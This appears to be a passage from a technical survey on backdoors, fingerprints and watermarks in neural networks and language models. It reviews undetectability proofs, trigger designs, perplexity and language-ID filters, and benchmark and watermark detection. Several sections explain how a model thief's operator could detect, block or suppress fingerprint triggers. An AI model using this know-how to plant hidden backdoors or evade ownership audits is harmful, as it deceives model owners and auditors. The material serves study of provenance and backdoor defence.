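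Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, did poorly. Each tries to reconstruct a trigger and judge whether it works suspiciously well. Choudhary and colleagues tested them on ten backdoored and ten noisy models for each combination of classifier and dataset. The mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, or 0.12 overall. These figures ignore the sign of each difference, so a detector scored higher even when it flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. With the signs restored, the overall mean is about 0.05. UNICORN did much better in some cases. On the convolutional network just described, it flagged 90% of backdoored models and 40% of noisy ones. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that such results illustrate the theorem but do not prove it. Also, none of the three detectors compares a model's weights with the original's.

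### A bound for auditors with unlimited computing

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that does not depend on the auditor's computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that reduces n numbers to m and stays frozen during training.
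- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that nearby inputs to them give nearby outputs and distant inputs give distant ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The secret is a pattern of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps almost to zero. Adding the pattern to any input leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the secret can feasibly find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Ordinary random matrices also contain such patterns, but nobody can feasibly find them. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility, but still couldn't tell whether a trainer had planted it.

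If a network's first layer reduces n numbers to m, the total variation distance between marked and honest networks is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test that nearly reaches this limit. A weight matrix with a planted pattern has almost no component along that pattern, so the squares of its entries tend to add up to slightly less than in an honest network. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the test has an advantage of about 0.03, so an auditor would be right 51.4% of the time if half the networks were marked. No other test can do better by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

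The protection is weaker when the first layer compresses less. In the demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues on small clothing images, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values. The same test would have an advantage of about 0.16 there, and they did not calculate an exact limit for those dimensions. Small advantages also accumulate across models. If a publisher marked 1,000 networks of the 10,000-to-100 kind, each with its own pattern, an auditor who pooled the test results could detect that the publisher marks its models with an advantage of about 0.74.

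Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the pattern as proof of ownership. Once the owner reveals it, anyone can check, with two queries and no access to the weights, that the network gives almost identical outputs for a blank input and for the pattern. A thief cannot forge such a proof even with the complete model, but anyone who sees the pattern can present it later. To prevent this, they propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces a checker without revealing the secret.

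This comes close to an ideal fingerprint, but few commercial models would meet its conditions. Even a classifier with ten categories is likely to break the second condition, because it reduces many numbers to ten and so cannot preserve distances. The demonstration avoided this problem by producing embeddings, vectors that represent images, instead of category labels. A language model also normally fails the first condition, because it starts with a trained table of token vectors.

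### Obfuscation and language models

One white-box theorem extends to language models, but it makes the demanding assumption that trainers obfuscate every network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unintelligible. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that a dishonest trainer can then plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find in the weights and that observers cannot reuse. The 2022 constructions could not combine these two properties. The version for language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary text.

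Honest trainers also have to obfuscate their models, since otherwise the obfuscation would reveal which models had been changed. The method requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient to use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

The guarantees differ most in the honest models they use for comparison:

| Construction | What the auditor can examine | Honest models in the comparison | Limit on detection |
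|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Answers to queries | The same classifier without the check | Negligible advantage in polynomial time |
| Tampered random features | All weights | Networks with one hidden layer of truly random weights | Negligible advantage in polynomial time for the cosine version |
| Sparse direction under noise | All weights | The original image classifier plus Gaussian noise | Advantage in polynomial time tends to zero as layers widen |
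| Pattern in a frozen first layer | All weights | Networks with an honestly drawn first layer | Advantage of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, with any amount of computing |
| Obfuscation | All weights | Obfuscated networks | Negligible advantage in polynomial time |

### When the original is public

If an owner marks a copy of a published model, anyone with both files can detect the change by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The original is a single known file, so its total variation distance from any altered version is 1, and no theorem can make the change undetectable. A proof can show at most that an observer can't tell which kind of change the owner made, and only among the kinds that honest publishers also make.

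With the sparse direction under noise, for instance, subtracting the original weights would show that a few columns in the final layers had changed and that the changes looked Gaussian. The proof shows only that an observer can't tell whether the noise contains a secret component. That may be enough to keep a customer from screening out models with a harmful trigger, since rejecting all noisy models would mean rejecting harmless ones. But a thief doesn't need to avoid false alarms. If honest publishers rarely add noise to selected columns, the noise itself suggests a mark, and the thief can remove it by restoring the original columns.

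For language models, the plausible innocent explanation for changed weights is ordinary fine-tuning. A comparable proof would need a precise distribution for the weight differences that such fine-tuning produces, and none of these works supplies one. Adding noise to a knowledge edit would not make the Sparse PCA theorem apply either, because the theorem requires a random direction with few non-zero coordinates, whereas the direction of an edit depends on the trigger's key and on the keys the owner wants to protect. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. None of the practical constructions covers editing or fine-tuning of a transformer, the standard design for language models.

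If the original model is unpublished, outsiders can't subtract its weights from the marked model's to find the changes. But the proofs for random features and frozen first layers require the owner to plant the secret before training starts, while fingerprinting methods usually add a mark to a finished model.

### What training data can install

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers parts of triggers from the weight differences of small language models. Khilar points out that the impossibility proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights. Someone who can only fine-tune a model on chosen examples has less freedom. In support, Khilar cites a theorem from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

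The theorem concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If this rule influences training only through the labels on a set of examples, and the resulting model applies the rule to new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule. Training data therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn any rule it can install by running the same procedure.

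The weights alone are not enough to reconstruct such rules, though Khilar describes the rules as reconstructible by someone with full access to the model. Kaneko's defender also needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide them. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't conflict with the proofs of undetectability.

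Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models applied it correctly to between 86% and 94% of new lists, and defenders with the same number of examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The models classified between 82% and 87% of their training examples correctly under this rule, but neither they nor the defenders did better than guessing on new lists.

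A fingerprint only requires the model to memorise examples, because the owner sends the exact phrases used in training. That would not be enough for an attacker who wants an endless supply of new triggers. A thief who already had the owner's phrases would have nothing left to reconstruct, and knowing some of them does not reveal the others if they follow no common rule. The theorem matters more for triggers built to a pattern, such as a secret prefix placed before any question. An operator who had identified enough of the owner's checks in the query log could learn the pattern and block future checks.

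A thief might also obtain examples from the model itself. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method, PICCOLO, to propose inputs, then labelled them by whether the model gave the secret response. The triggers required one to ten particular strings to appear together. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With nine, some attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding, and with ten, most did. The search was given the secret response, which a thief would have to guess. Guessing is easier when the response is the name of a well-known model.

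Knowledge editing falls outside Kaneko's theorem because the owner writes to the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues (2024) also wrote to the weights directly, to build cryptographic functions into a transformer, but according to Kaneko they claim only that nobody can elicit the secret response, not that the mark is invisible. The calculations behind fingerprint edits also do nothing to make the update resemble an ordinary change.

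## Tests on triggers and responses

There is no proof that the fingerprints owners add to language models by fine-tuning or editing are imperceptible, so the evidence comes from experiments. The simplest experiments test only whether perplexity filters catch the trigger and whether ordinary prompts activate the fingerprint by accident, without examining the weights. Both results depend heavily on the wording of the trigger, which the owner chooses before changing any weights.

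### Trigger designs

Instructional Fingerprinting and many methods after it use garbled text as triggers. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, the first version of *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) built such triggers from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens from the model's vocabulary.

For FPEdit, Wang and colleagues chose short natural phrases in capital letters as triggers, such as "MODEL OWNER", "TAXONOMIC GENUS" and "INITIAL RELEASE". The marked model responds to "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT". Each trigger should pass for a short query, and the unmarked model should be very unlikely to give the chosen response. The marked model doesn't need to give that response to paraphrases of the trigger, since doing so would only add accidental matches.

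In the later version of their paper, Li and colleagues make mixed-language triggers by translating randomly chosen words of an English phrase into randomly chosen languages. They discard variants with too little mixing and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. One such trigger joins the Chinese for "unique" to the Russian for "identifier".

In *EditMF*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mark models with made-up facts about novels that do not exist. They had a commercial language model generate lists of 256 authors, 256 titles and 256 protagonists. A cryptographic hash turns the owner's identity into 24 bits, and each group of eight bits selects an entry from one of the lists, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. The owner then edits the model to name the selected protagonist when someone asks about that author and title. In one example, the unmarked model names Elias Thornfield as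 the protagonist of Caleb Thornfield's *The Golden Legacy*, and the marked model names Valen Aurelius. Both answers are invented, so an operator who reads the marked model's reply sees only an ordinary language-model mistake.

ImF, an earlier method from largely the same team, hides the mark in the answer. The trigger is an ordinary question, and the answer is fluent text whose word choices encode the owner's bits, a technique called steganography. For example, if the question is what to take on a walk in the hills, "coat" and "jacket" might be about equally likely to follow "Take a warm". The owner could let "coat" stand for 0 and "jacket" for 1, and encode further bits at similar points in the answer. The owner then trains the model to give exactly this answer. Another user who asks the same question gets a sensible reply and has no reason to suspect a mark. An operator could still detect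 the mark from unusually high probabilities for the wording.

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers that combine two cues, a style and a specific detail within it. One trigger is computer code in which a variable has an odd name, such as fp_D98904. Another is a request in Shakespearean prose that contains particular words. When both cues are present, the model replies "I AM A LIVE". The training data also pairs texts containing only one cue with normal answers, so that neither cue is enough alone. The owner embeds the mark with LoRA and can generate new triggers from the same rule if old ones leak.

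### Perplexity filters

A trigger's perplexity depends on its text and the model that scores it, not on the method used to embed the mark in the weights. Low perplexity therefore supports the trigger's design, but it cannot show that editing is harder to notice than fine-tuning.

With Llama as the scoring model, the filter of Li and colleagues rejects queries that score above 159.21, which is three standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A stricter filter, set at one standard deviation above that average, would have a cut-off of 68.22 + 30.33 = 98.55. Garbled triggers fail both filters. Natural phrases averaged 104, which is above the stricter cut-off but well below the looser one. Mixed-language triggers averaged 96, which passes both filters but is only about two points below the stricter cut-off.

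The same calculation for all three scoring models gives:

| Scoring model | Ordinary prompts (standard deviation) | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Garbled | Natural phrases | Mixed-language, as chosen | Mixed-language, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68.22 (30.33) | 98.55 | 159.21 | 1,135 | 104 | 96 | 119 |
| Mistral | 56.72 (37.89) | 94.61 | 170.39 | 909 | 90 | 55 | 94 |
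| Qwen | 101.97 (66.36) | 168.33 | 301.05 | 1,860 | 265 | 153 | 259 |

The last column shows that mixing languages does little to lower perplexity. On average, the mixed-language variants have slightly higher perplexity than natural phrases with Llama and Mistral and slightly lower perplexity with Qwen. The advantage of the chosen triggers comes from picking the most probable variant of each phrase, and an owner could select natural phrases in the same way. The figures are averages, so individual triggers may exceed the cut-off even where the average is below it.

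If perplexities followed a bell curve, the strict filter would reject about 16% of ordinary prompts and the loose filter about 0.1%. Real perplexities have a long tail of high scores, so the loose filter could reject more, but never more than 10%, whatever the shape of the distribution. An operator looking for garbled triggers can avoid most of these false rejections by setting the cut-off at 500, which is 14 standard deviations above the Llama average for ordinary prompts and less than half the average for garbled triggers.

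Wang and colleagues scored triggers with a different Llama model. Their natural phrases averaged 43, compared with 60 for one set of ordinary prompts and 26 for another, while the garbled triggers of Instructional Fingerprinting averaged 1,813. Average scores were even worse for UTF (6,792), which builds triggers from tokens the model rarely saw in training, and ProFlingo (15,827), which searches for odd prompts that draw a wrong answer from an unaltered model. The ranking agrees with that of Li and colleagues, but the score for natural phrases is less than half theirs. The operator chooses the scoring model, so an owner can't be sure that a trigger that passes one filter will pass another.

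Marks added by fine-tuning can have fluent triggers. The code triggers of Xu and colleagues had an average perplexity of 13 under Mistral and 39 under a Llama model. Their Shakespearean triggers averaged 104 and 276, and the garbled triggers of Instructional Fingerprinting averaged 410 and 1,048. Code has low perplexity because its syntax makes many tokens predictable.

An operator can also check features other than perplexity. A query of two words in capitals, or of one Chinese and one Russian word, may have unremarkable perplexity and still be rare in a particular service's traffic. A simple rule could send such queries to an unmarked model, and customers would hardly notice.

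### Accidental activation

Natural trigger phrases pass perplexity filters because they resemble what people write, but this also makes them easier to set off by chance. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the English phrases into everyday questions. Models marked with natural phrases gave the secret response about 60 to 68% of the time when an uppercase phrase came at the end of a sentence, while models with mixed-language marks never gave it.

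The trigger's position probably matters because the internal vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and a knowledge edit attaches the response to the trigger's last token. If a question ends with the trigger, the vector at that token can resemble the one the trigger produces alone, and the answer begins immediately afterwards. Words after the trigger would tend to lead the model to a different answer.

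These percentages apply only to prompts that already contain the phrase. How often real users would trigger the mark also depends on how often they type the phrase. A question could easily end with "initial release", but few people would type those words in capitals.

The comparison also favours the mixed-language marks. Li and colleagues built the test prompts from the English phrases, so the prompts contained the exact triggers of the natural-language marks but only the English originals of the mixed ones. A score of zero shows that the English phrase does not activate a mark tied to its Chinese-Russian version. It does not show what would happen if a sentence ended with the mixed trigger itself, or with another phrase in the same two languages. Only MCEdit, their own editing method, used mixed-language triggers in this comparison, while the other methods used English phrases. The triggers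 alone may therefore explain the difference in accidental activation, and the test provides no evidence that MCEdit writes a more selective mark.

Wang and colleagues tested for accidental activation by sending 1,000 ordinary prompts to each of four marked models, and none produced a secret response. This test is easier to pass because it uses a random sample of prompts without inserting the triggers. Zero activations in 1,000 prompts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 activations per million queries.

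Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a mark embedded by fine-tuning and counted three activations in 10,000 ordinary prompts (0.03%). They quote rates of 3% for Instructional Fingerprinting and up to 10% for Chain & Hash from earlier work. Chain & Hash uses ordinary questions as triggers and picks the responses with a cryptographic hash. Xu and colleagues included the examples with only one cue to reduce false activations, but they did not measure the effect of those examples separately.

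Wu and colleagues pursue the same aim in an edited model with "neighbourhood prompts", which change one part of the trigger. For example, a prompt might ask about *The Golden Legacy* as a work by Nathaniel Eastwood, or about another novel by Caleb Thornfield. The model should give the marked response only if both author and title match. They also use paraphrases of the real trigger so that the response survives rewording, which means more questions can set it off. But neither the author nor the book exists, so an ordinary user has little reason to ask any of these questions.

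### Mixed scripts and language identifiers

An operator could also look for queries that combine several writing systems. Li and colleagues argue that mixed-language triggers would blend in because people in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore often mix languages. They compared their triggers with three collections of mixed text: Chinese-English conversations from Hong Kong, Chinese-English test questions, and Arabic-English test questions.

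| Text | Scripts per sentence | Rate of switching between scripts | Language-mixing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong conversations | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Chinese-English questions | 2.01 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Arabic-English questions | 2.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Mixed-language triggers | 2.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues describe the overall distribution as comparable to natural text and the triggers' switching rate of 0.58 as "on par with" the 0.38 of the Chinese-English questions, though it is about 50% higher. The number of scripts differs more. The triggers average 2.70 scripts with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is what ten triggers would give if seven used three scripts and three used two. The figures for the two sets of mixed-language questions correspond to about one sentence in a hundred with a third script. If these breakdowns are right, an operator who flagged every query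 with three or more scripts would catch 70% of the triggers and wrongly flag about 1% of the questions, a distinguishing advantage of 0.69. Only the language-mixing score supports the claim that the triggers look natural, and only in comparison with the Arabic-English questions.

The measurements used five-token triggers, while the main experiments used two-word ones. A two-word trigger will usually have no more than two scripts, so it would escape this rule, but it may still combine two languages that few people mix, such as Chinese and Russian. Li and colleagues reply that real multilingual text often involves more than two languages and that owners can choose a less conspicuous combination. That is reasonable, but it brings back the original trade-off, because a combination that many people use is harder to filter but more likely to appear in a real query.

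In July 2026, Cui and colleagues tried to improve on these triggers with a design called LCF. They start with a sentence in one of twelve languages, including Bengali, Dutch and Vietnamese, and replace some of its noun phrases with equivalents from a second language that has relatively little training data. To choose replacements, they measure how far a word lies from its nearest neighbours in a space where similar meanings are close together, then divide that distance by the number of tokens in the word. A word with a distance of 0.9 and three tokens scores 0.3, so it could be replaced by one with a distance of 0.8 and two tokens, which scores 0.4. They also borrow grammar from the second language, such as its word order or suffixes. To check a copy, the owner puts the trigger inside a longer question about the culture of the main language.

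LCF triggers had an average perplexity of 96, compared with 104 for the earlier mixed-language triggers, 153 for natural phrases and about 1,300 for garbled text. Ordinary prompts averaged 89.5 with a standard deviation of 80, so the strict cut-off is 169.5. All three readable designs average below that, so the improvement from 104 to 96 makes no practical difference. LCF's smaller standard deviation may help more. It is 10, compared with 49 for the mixed-language triggers and 140 for natural phrases, so far fewer individual triggers should exceed the cut-off. Cui and colleagues give 102 as the highest score of any LCF trigger, which can't be right, because 102 is the average for the Indonesian triggers and these have a standard deviation of 11. Scores in this range are still well below the cut-off.

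Cui and colleagues also tested fastText and CLD3, two programs that identify the language of a text. The programs flagged 37.4% of bare LCF triggers as mixed or in the wrong language, but only 4.1% of triggers inside a longer question, compared with 3.1% of natural questions in the same languages. The surrounding question therefore reduces the distinguishing advantage from 0.34 to 0.01, an estimate they call preliminary. The comparison assumes that the service already receives questions in these languages. Even a natural Bengali question could attract attention on a service with only English-speaking customers.

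To test for accidental activation, Cui and colleagues used the original single-language sentences from which they had made the triggers. Plain questions activated the mark about 0.3% of the time on a small Qwen model, and questions with the cultural framing never did. Like the test by Li and colleagues, this shows that the source sentences rarely activate the mark, but it doesn't cover other text that mixes the same languages. Cui and colleagues also gave each embedding method its own triggers, so their imperceptibility results apply to LCF's wording and framing and provide no evidence for their editing method.

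### The same triggers with different embedding methods

The closest comparison of embedding methods with the same triggers is in the September 2025 version of the paper by Li and colleagues. They made 20 garbled triggers with a single shared response, wrote ten of them into each model and kept the other ten back. A selective mark would respond to the first ten and ignore the rest. For some methods they added two sets of 30 strings. One combined classical Chinese, Japanese katakana characters and random tokens in a fixed order, and the other shuffled Arabic, Japanese hiragana characters and emojis. These are the shares of strings that set off the mark in a Llama model:

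| Method | Ten embedded triggers | Ten similar strings | Chinese, katakana and random tokens | Arabic, hiragana and emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 100% | 27% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| R-ROME, a variant of ROME | 90% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RLEdit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UltraEdit, another editor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Llama, AlphaEdit and R-ROME were more selective than LoRA, while RLEdit and UltraEdit were less selective. Each set had ten strings, so the gap between AlphaEdit and LoRA was only three strings. On a larger Qwen model, the version edited with AlphaEdit responded to none of the similar strings, though AlphaEdit had also failed to write two of its ten triggers. The R-ROME version responded to 80% of the similar strings, and the LoRA, RLEdit and UltraEdit versions responded to all of them. The results suggest that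 some editing methods produce a more selective mark than this LoRA setup, but they rule out the claim that all editing methods do.

The model's internal vectors for different garbled strings lie close together and far from those for normal prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why a mark the owner intended for ten particular strings can end up responding to garbled text in general. The shared response may make this worse, because the embedded examples don't require the model to tell one garbled string from another.

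A mark embedded with RLEdit or UltraEdit would have been easy to find without the exact trigger, because a random mixture of Arabic and emojis was enough to produce the secret response. If a model gave the same answer to many unrelated nonsense strings, an auditor would have a strong hint that it carries a mark.

Xu and colleagues tried a more systematic search called Token Forcing, which feeds the model single tokens from its vocabulary and checks whether a fingerprint response appears. They ran it with the token alone, after a beginning-of-text marker, and inside a standard chat template. The detection rate was 100% for Instructional Fingerprinting in all three versions, between 10% and 50% for Chain & Hash, and zero for DNF. They embedded all of these marks with LoRA, so the differences come from the triggers, responses and training examples. The test favours DNF because a single token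 cannot supply both of its cues. The researchers also searched for known responses, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise a suspicious reply without knowing its wording.

Wang and colleagues varied the trigger and the embedding method separately, but measured only whether the mark worked. With natural phrases, the success rate was 72.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 100% for FPEdit. With garbled triggers, it was only about 7% for FPEdit, while fine-tuning with Instructional Fingerprinting averaged 93.8% in a related test. FPEdit's low perplexity therefore comes from its natural phrases, though its editing method makes those phrases more reliable. Another editing method, AlphaEdit, does work with garbled triggers, since Li and colleagues used it to write all ten into Llama.

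### Defensive system instructions

An operator who can't identify the trigger may still be able to suppress the response. Most chat services put a system instruction before the user's query to tell the model how to behave, and the operator can add a warning against fingerprint-like replies. Wu and colleagues tested such an instruction on six Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the average success rates, with two versions of each older method, one written by LoRA and one by full fine-tuning:

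| Fingerprint | Embedding method | Before the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | LoRA | 83% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | LoRA | 37% | 13% |
| ImF | LoRA | 85% | 72% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 97% |
| ImF | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| EditMF | Knowledge editing | 100% | 93% |

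The gap between EditMF's 93% and the LoRA marks' 0 to 72% is partly due to many of the LoRA marks being weak to begin with. ImF with LoRA kept 84% of its original success rate, not much less than EditMF's 93%. Chain & Hash and ImF both did slightly better than EditMF when Wu and colleagues embedded them by full fine-tuning.

Each method in this test also has its own triggers and responses, so the result can't be attributed to editing. Instructional Fingerprinting fell to zero with both kinds of fine-tuning, which suggests that its garbled triggers are the weakness. The other methods use readable questions, and for two of them full fine-tuning made the response much harder to suppress than LoRA did. To isolate the effect of editing, Wu and colleagues would also have had to embed the same questions about invented novels by fine-tuning.

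## Tests on ordinary behaviour and text

An outsider who never finds the trigger may still notice a mark if it has changed the model's everyday answers. Standard tests would measure any loss of skill, and comparing large amounts of text could reveal a shift in wording. A fingerprint should cause neither change, but a text watermark has to change the wording of nearly everything the model writes so that the owner can recognise any passage of reasonable length.

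### Benchmark scores

Developers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Li and colleagues tested models on four of them before and after marking: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TinyMMLU (100 questions on academic subjects). These are the average scores, in per cent, from the latest version of their paper. All the marking methods here used natural phrases as triggers.

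| Model | Unmarked | LoRA | AlphaEdit | FPEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.52 | 58.39 | 64.05 | 64.42 | 62.45 |
| Mistral | 73.48 | 61.47 | 72.99 | 72.95 | 72.33 |
| Qwen | 75.18 | 60.66 | 75.21 | 75.49 | 74.90 |

LoRA lowered benchmark performance by 6 to 15 points, while no edit lowered it by more than about 2. Most of Qwen's drop came from two benchmarks. Its BoolQ score fell from 80% to 49%, which is close to chance, and its RTE score fell from 77% to 54%. Its science score fell by less than 4 points. An auditor who knew this could ask only yes-or-no questions.

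Qwen's perplexity on Wikipedia text shows a similar pattern, rising from 9.71 to 13.68 after LoRA but only to 9.72 after FPEdit. However, another editing method, RLEdit, raised Llama's perplexity from 11.05 to 11.69, slightly more than LoRA did.

Wu and colleagues report an even smaller effect for EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels. Across ten benchmarks and six models, the average score went from 58.58% before marking to 58.57% after. The largest change was a 0.30-point drop on one of the small Qwen models. In the same comparison, models with fine-tuned fingerprints averaged between 49.9% and 54.2%.

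The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues weakens this evidence that fine-tuning is much easier to notice than editing. In that version, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the Llama average only from 64.51% to 63.64%, and all ten fingerprints worked. In the latest version, the drop was seven times as large and only six of the ten worked. The unmarked model scored almost the same in both versions, so the difference comes from how Li and colleagues wrote the marks.

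The first version used garbled triggers with one shared response, while the latest used natural phrases with varied responses. Training on garbled strings may interfere less with ordinary answers because the strings have little in common with normal prompts. For the latest version, Li and colleagues also trained for five passes through the data, at a learning rate chosen to balance fingerprinting success against damage to the model. Either these settings were poor or natural phrases are harder to embed with LoRA, but too much changed between the versions to tell which.

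Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning results also vary too much to represent fine-tuning in general. Instructional Fingerprinting by full fine-tuning lowered the score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights by 0.5 points and that of one with seven billion by 15 points. This gap suggests that the training settings suited only the smaller model. A stronger baseline would include Nasery and colleagues' precautions against large weight changes.

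Some editing methods did worse than LoRA in the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues. R-ROME averaged 63.44%, just below LoRA, and Malmen, which uses a hypernetwork, averaged 60.82% and raised perplexity from 11 to 55. WISE, which keeps new answers in an added memory module, averaged 56.95%. The best edits change benchmark scores only a little, but careful fine-tuning may not change them much more.

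### How many questions an auditor needs

The size of a loss determines how many questions an auditor must ask to notice it. Suppose that the auditor gives separate random sets of n questions to the suspect and to an unmarked reference model, and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. If the models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

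questions. For Llama after LoRA, the rates are 0.6452 and 0.5839. The square of 2.80 is 7.84, the bracket is 0.472 and the squared difference is 0.00376, which gives about 1,000 questions per model. After FPEdit the difference is only 0.001, so the auditor needs about 3.6 million.

| Marked model | Unmarked score | Marked score | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LoRA | 75.18 | 60.66 | 160 |
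| Llama, LoRA, latest version | 64.52 | 58.39 | 1,000 |
| Llama, LoRA, first version | 64.51 | 63.64 | 48,000 |
| Small Qwen, EditMF | 54.05 | 53.75 | 430,000 |
| Llama, FPEdit | 64.52 | 64.42 | 3.6 million |

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, that each benchmark supplies the same number of them, and that the measured scores are the true success rates. The last assumption is doubtful for small differences, because one changed answer on TinyMMLU moves the four-benchmark average by 0.25 points, more than the FPEdit effect. A test with these error rates has a distinguishing advantage of 0.75, but only for telling the marked model from this reference.

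An auditor needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because much of the variation in scores comes from some questions being harder than others. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the difference in scores. Suppose FPEdit turned 1.05% of answers from right to wrong and 0.95% from wrong to right. The net loss would still be 0.1 points, but about 157,000 shared questions would be enough to detect it. If the auditor can run both models without random sampling, on the same software and hardware, a single different answer shows that they are not identical.

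Output probabilities reveal even more. If marking lowers the probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.69, an auditor who sees only sampled replies needs about 33,000 from each model to detect the change, but a single query is enough if the auditor can see the probabilities to two decimal places.

An unchanged average benchmark score is weak evidence that a model behaves as it did before. FPEdit lowered Llama's average by only 0.10 points because gains and losses on individual benchmarks nearly cancelled out. BoolQ fell by 0.52 points and TinyMMLU by 1.00, while RTE rose by 1.04 and ARC-Challenge by 0.08. Wu and colleagues say that EditMF avoids significant changes to the model's sampling probabilities, but benchmark accuracy can't establish that, let alone formal black-box undetectability.

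All these comparisons need a reference model, and ordinary fine-tuning for another purpose could also explain a lower score.

### Watermarks that change all generated text

Most text watermarks are added at the sampling step, when software picks each token using the model's probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can sample without the watermark. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put the watermark in the weights instead, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text.

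A language model's last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the design of Christ and colleagues, part of this score is a bias that is the same in every context. The owner draws a random number Δ for each token from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers is the secret key. If ε = 0.5, the change for a token one standard deviation from the mean is Δ = +0.5 or −0.5. Relative to a token with Δ = 0, the first makes the token about 65% more likely and the second about 39% less likely.

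To check a text, the owner adds up the Δ of each distinct token in it. In unrelated text, the positive and negative values roughly cancel. Marked text contains more tokens with positive values, so its total tends to be higher. If the model had many equally likely choices at every step, the average Δ of the tokens it picked would be ε². With 100 distinct tokens and ε = 0.5, the expected total would be 25. For unrelated text, it would be 0, with a standard deviation of 5.

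Real text is more predictable than that, which leaves less randomness for the watermark to use. Christ and colleagues tested responses of about 300 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With ε at 0.5 or more, the owner recognised at least 80% of the responses that had 20 or more different tokens. A fainter watermark needs longer text. They estimate that ε = 0.3 requires at least 125 different tokens for the guarantee to be meaningful, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

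They also prove, under certain assumptions, that an attacker who doesn't know the original biases can't remove the watermark without ruining the model's text. The proof doesn't cover whether the attacker can detect the watermark. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, point out that standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral have no biases in the last layer, so an owner who marks one of these models has to add them. Anyone who knows the standard design and reads the list of the model's components will notice the addition, without needing a reference model, and can delete it.

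If the original model is public and has such biases, subtracting them from the marked model's biases gives all the secret numbers. A thief could then remove the watermark or use the numbers to write text that appears to come from the marked model.

An outsider without the weights can compare word frequencies in text from the watermarked model and the original. If the watermark raises a word's frequency from 10 to 15 in every 10,000 tokens, the outsider would need about 78,000 tokens from each model to detect the change with the same error rates as before, treating tokens as independent.

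Other owners avoid the extra component by training the watermark into the existing weights. They generate text with a watermark added at the sampling step and train the model to imitate that text. In one comparison by Xue and colleagues, strengthening the watermark improved the owner's detection score from 0.84 to 0.99 but raised the text's perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0. The detection score is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The rise in perplexity could also help outsiders detect the watermark.

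The rule that selects the favoured tokens can depend on the tokens before them, and the more tokens it depends on, the harder it is for a model to learn. When the rule depended on two preceding tokens instead of one or none, the owner's detection was only 0.54 even at the higher strength. Xue and colleagues therefore train the rule together with the model, so that the rule uses patterns the model can learn. Their method, OpenMark, detects 92% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its text has about 20% lower perplexity than text from the strongest earlier method.

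### Testing for a watermark without its key

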